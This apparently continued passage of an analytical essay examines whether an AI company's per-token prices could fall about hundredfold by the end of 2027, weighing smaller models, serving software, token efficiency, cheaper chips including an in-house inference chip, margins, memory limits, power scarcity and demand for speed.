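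ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an independent result for a later model. With the standard software, Astra scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,000. When its reasoning was kept and its history compacted, it scored 99.9 per cent for about $19,000. The total cost fell only 1.4-fold, although the cost per percentage point fell 2.2-fold. The total may have fallen less because output tokens are only part of it, and because a stronger model may have wasted less to begin with.

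OpenAI makes smaller savings of the same kind in its own agents. By default, the agents accept at most 10,000 tokens from any tool. They load the descriptions of many tools only when needed. They also add new material at the end of the history, because the system can reuse earlier work only if the beginning of the text is unchanged.

### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips rose about 49 per cent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. If that rate continues, the cost of computing will fall about 2.2-fold over the 704 days of Altman's forecast, with a range of 1.8- to 2.7-fold.

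OpenAI's average cost will probably fall more slowly, because the company still runs chips it acquired earlier. The estimate is also based on arithmetic speed, but memory speed is often the bottleneck when serving models.

OpenAI hopes to do better with its own chip. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, which it designed with the chip company Broadcom solely for running language models. In August it reported that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems it was compared with. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* identifies these as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, and adds that the GB300 still did 20 to 25 per cent more work per chip package than Jalapeño.

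Those Nvidia systems are a generation old. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) argue that Nvidia's new Rubin is a fairer comparison. The two chips produce about the same number of output tokens per dollar, even though only Rubin used speculative decoding. The analysts think this technique reduces the cost per token three- to fivefold, so Jalapeño could become much cheaper if it used it too.

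The analysts watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the figures. The tests also used older open-weight models and single requests instead of the long histories that agents build up.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip will probably arrive too late to contribute much to the forecast cost reduction. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place in 2026. Shan and colleagues expect most of the production at the end of 2027. The chip could still lower the cost of one product before then, if OpenAI used the first chips to run Luna's successor.

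### Margins, losses and competition

A company can lower its price without technical progress by accepting a thinner margin. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* puts OpenAI's gross margin at 39 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33 per cent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, which for OpenAI are mainly the costs of running its models. If API sales earned the same margin, OpenAI could cut prices by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6, before selling at a loss. The figure covers the whole company, so the API's margin could be quite different. A 70 per cent margin would allow a 3.3-fold cut.

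OpenAI's overall losses might suggest that it already sells tokens below cost. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) adds that this leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares. But the figures for the first quarter show that a loss of this size can coexist with a profit on serving:

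| First quarter of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7 billion |
| Direct costs, at a 39% gross margin | $3.5 billion |
| Gross profit | $2.2 billion |
| All other operating costs | $11.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $9.3 billion |

Customers as a group paid more than it cost to serve them. The loss came from other spending, such as research, training new models and staff. Dina reports that Anthropic, which sells similar products, had an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent in the third quarter, so this kind of business doesn't have to lose money.

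Even if its average margin is positive, OpenAI could be selling Luna below cost and making up the difference on Sol. The best outside evidence against a large subsidy is that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash sells for slightly less than GPT-6 Luna. DeepSeek could be subsidizing its model too, but other firms can host it, and they have little reason to do so at a loss.

Cheap Chinese models also help explain why OpenAI lowered its prices. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, OpenAI cut the prices of two recent models after corporate customers had moved some tasks to Chinese ones. Axios described the same pressure in July. OpenAI credited efficiency for the cuts. The two accounts can both be true, since OpenAI could have been able to afford lower prices because of efficiency gains and passed the savings on because of competition.

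The cuts do not seem to have hurt OpenAI's revenue, which rose almost 50 per cent in the third quarter. Dina cites a Bloomberg report that lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons. Total business spending on AI barely grew in August and September, according to Ramp's data, so OpenAI may have gained partly by taking business from its rivals. That gives it a reason to cut prices again, but its rivals can cut theirs too.

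### A product that reaches 100

One way to reach a hundredfold cut between January 2026 and the end of 2027 is

10 × 2 × 1.5 × 2.2 × 1.5 = 99

The table gives a plausible range for each factor and the total if only that factor changes.

| Source of the saving | Assumed saving | Plausible range | Total fall across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller and sparser models | 10 times | 4 to 20 times | 40 to 198 times |
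| Serving software | 2 times | 1.4 to 3 times | 69 to 149 times |
| Fewer tokens per task | 1.5 times | 0.7 to 3 times | 46 to 198 times |
| Cheaper chips | 2.2 times | 1.8 to 2.7 times | 81 to 122 times |
| Thinner margin | 1.5 times | 1 to 1.6 times | 66 to 106 times |

The range for chips comes from Epoch AI's interval, and the upper limit for margins comes from OpenAI's gross margin. The low figure for software is the 1.44-fold saving OpenAI reported. The other figures are judgements. The token range goes below 1 because a small model may need more reasoning to match a large one.

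The total depends most on smaller models. Their assumed tenfold saving equals that of all the other sources combined, and its range is also among the widest. If smaller models cut costs only fourfold, the total saving is 40-fold even if every other assumption holds.

The example is optimistic compared with past research. Its first three factors multiply to 30, or about 5.8-fold a year. The MIT team's estimate of algorithmic progress, which includes much the same improvements, is only about threefold a year. At that pace, the three factors would multiply to about 9, and the total saving would be about 30-fold.

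Luna's price would need to fall only another 4.2-fold. If chips improve at the rate Epoch AI reports, they would contribute about 1.5-fold by the end of 2027, and another round of software savings like July's would contribute 1.44-fold. A successor to Luna could supply the remaining factor of about 1.9 if it needed roughly half the computing per token.

### How much AI can improve its own serving

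OpenAI's engineers expect savings to come faster as its models get better at finding them. For example, Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI used Codex to write much of the Jalapeño chip's software, and that the chip's output more than doubled at some speeds in under two weeks. AI also helped design the chip, shrinking two of its main components by 8 and 10 per cent.

Early software for a new chip has a lot of waste to remove, so the doubling is a poor guide to how much mature systems can improve. July's 1.44-fold gain is a better guide. A 100-fold saving from software alone would take about 13 gains of that size, or one every eight weeks from the town hall to the end of 2027.

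The savings from software are also limited for a given model and chip. Erdil estimated that Llama 3 70B would use about 17 per cent of an H100's arithmetic capacity when writing output at a commercially attractive speed, so perfect software could make it at most about six times cheaper to run. AI can get past that limit by designing better models and chips, but those take longer to build and test than new kernels.

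### Memory and long histories

Agents face a harder limit because of the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the text the model has read so far. The chip must read this cache to generate each token. Requests in a batch share each read of the model's parameters, but each request has its own cache, so larger batches don't reduce the amount of cache read per request.

Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, whose cache takes up about 360 kilobytes per token of history. With a history of 100,000 tokens, the chip has to read 36 gigabytes for every new token. On a rented H100, that reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, 43 times the forecast's target of 14 cents.

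Better designs reduce this cost. DeepSeek-V3 needs only about 60 kilobytes per token, which lowers it to about $1.01. Jalapeño's memory is 4.7 times as fast as an H100's, which would lower it further to 22 cents if the chip cost the same per hour. Speculative decoding, at about three tokens per run, would then bring it to 7 cents. Compaction also helps by keeping histories short. However, newer chips will probably cost more per hour, and the price has to cover other costs. The target therefore seems physically possible for agents with long histories, but only if several improvements arrive together.

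### Scarce power and chips

Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's main constraint is electrical power for its data centres, not money or space. Getting a new grid connection often takes longer than building a data centre or installing chips. OpenAI's engineers wrote in July that demand for its models was growing faster than capacity.

Electricity is fairly cheap. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 700-watt chip like Jalapeño uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour, while renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour. Scarce power therefore keeps prices up mainly by limiting how many tokens OpenAI can sell.

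The best reply to this argument is that efficiency also increases supply. The analysts found that Nvidia's Rubin system produced 5.4 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 system, so OpenAI would get several times as many tokens from each megawatt it moved to such chips, if it could buy them. The price cuts of July and September came while computing capacity was scarce, which suggests that competition can lower prices despite a shortage, at least for small models.

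### What small models can know

Models store facts in their parameters, so the cheapest models could have too few parameters to match GPT-5.2 across all subjects, even if they reason equally well. GPT-5.6 Luna's weak results on long documents may be an early sign of other such limits.

Sparse models partly solve the problem because they can hold many parameters while using few for each token, but all of those parameters still take up expensive memory. A small model can also look facts up, but web search fees would offset much of the saving. A small model's limited knowledge matters much less when the customer supplies the information, as in sorting messages or summarizing a contract.

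### Demand for speed

In January, Altman cautioned that customers might prefer speed to lower prices. Chips have to exchange data as they work, and the amount grows with the size of the batch, so faster service usually needs smaller batches, which cost more per token.

Erdil found that prices and speeds in 2024 were consistent with a token's value to customers rising with roughly the cube of its speed. By that rule, a customer would pay up to eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that caters to this demand by running GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster on Cerebras chips. When capacity is scarce, OpenAI may earn more by using it for fast, expensive tokens than for slow, cheap ones.

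But many jobs don't need speed. A delay of a few minutes hardly matters for agents that work in the background, like those the executive had in mind. OpenAI already sells slower service at a discount, so other customers' demand for speed doesn't have to keep prices high for this kind of work.
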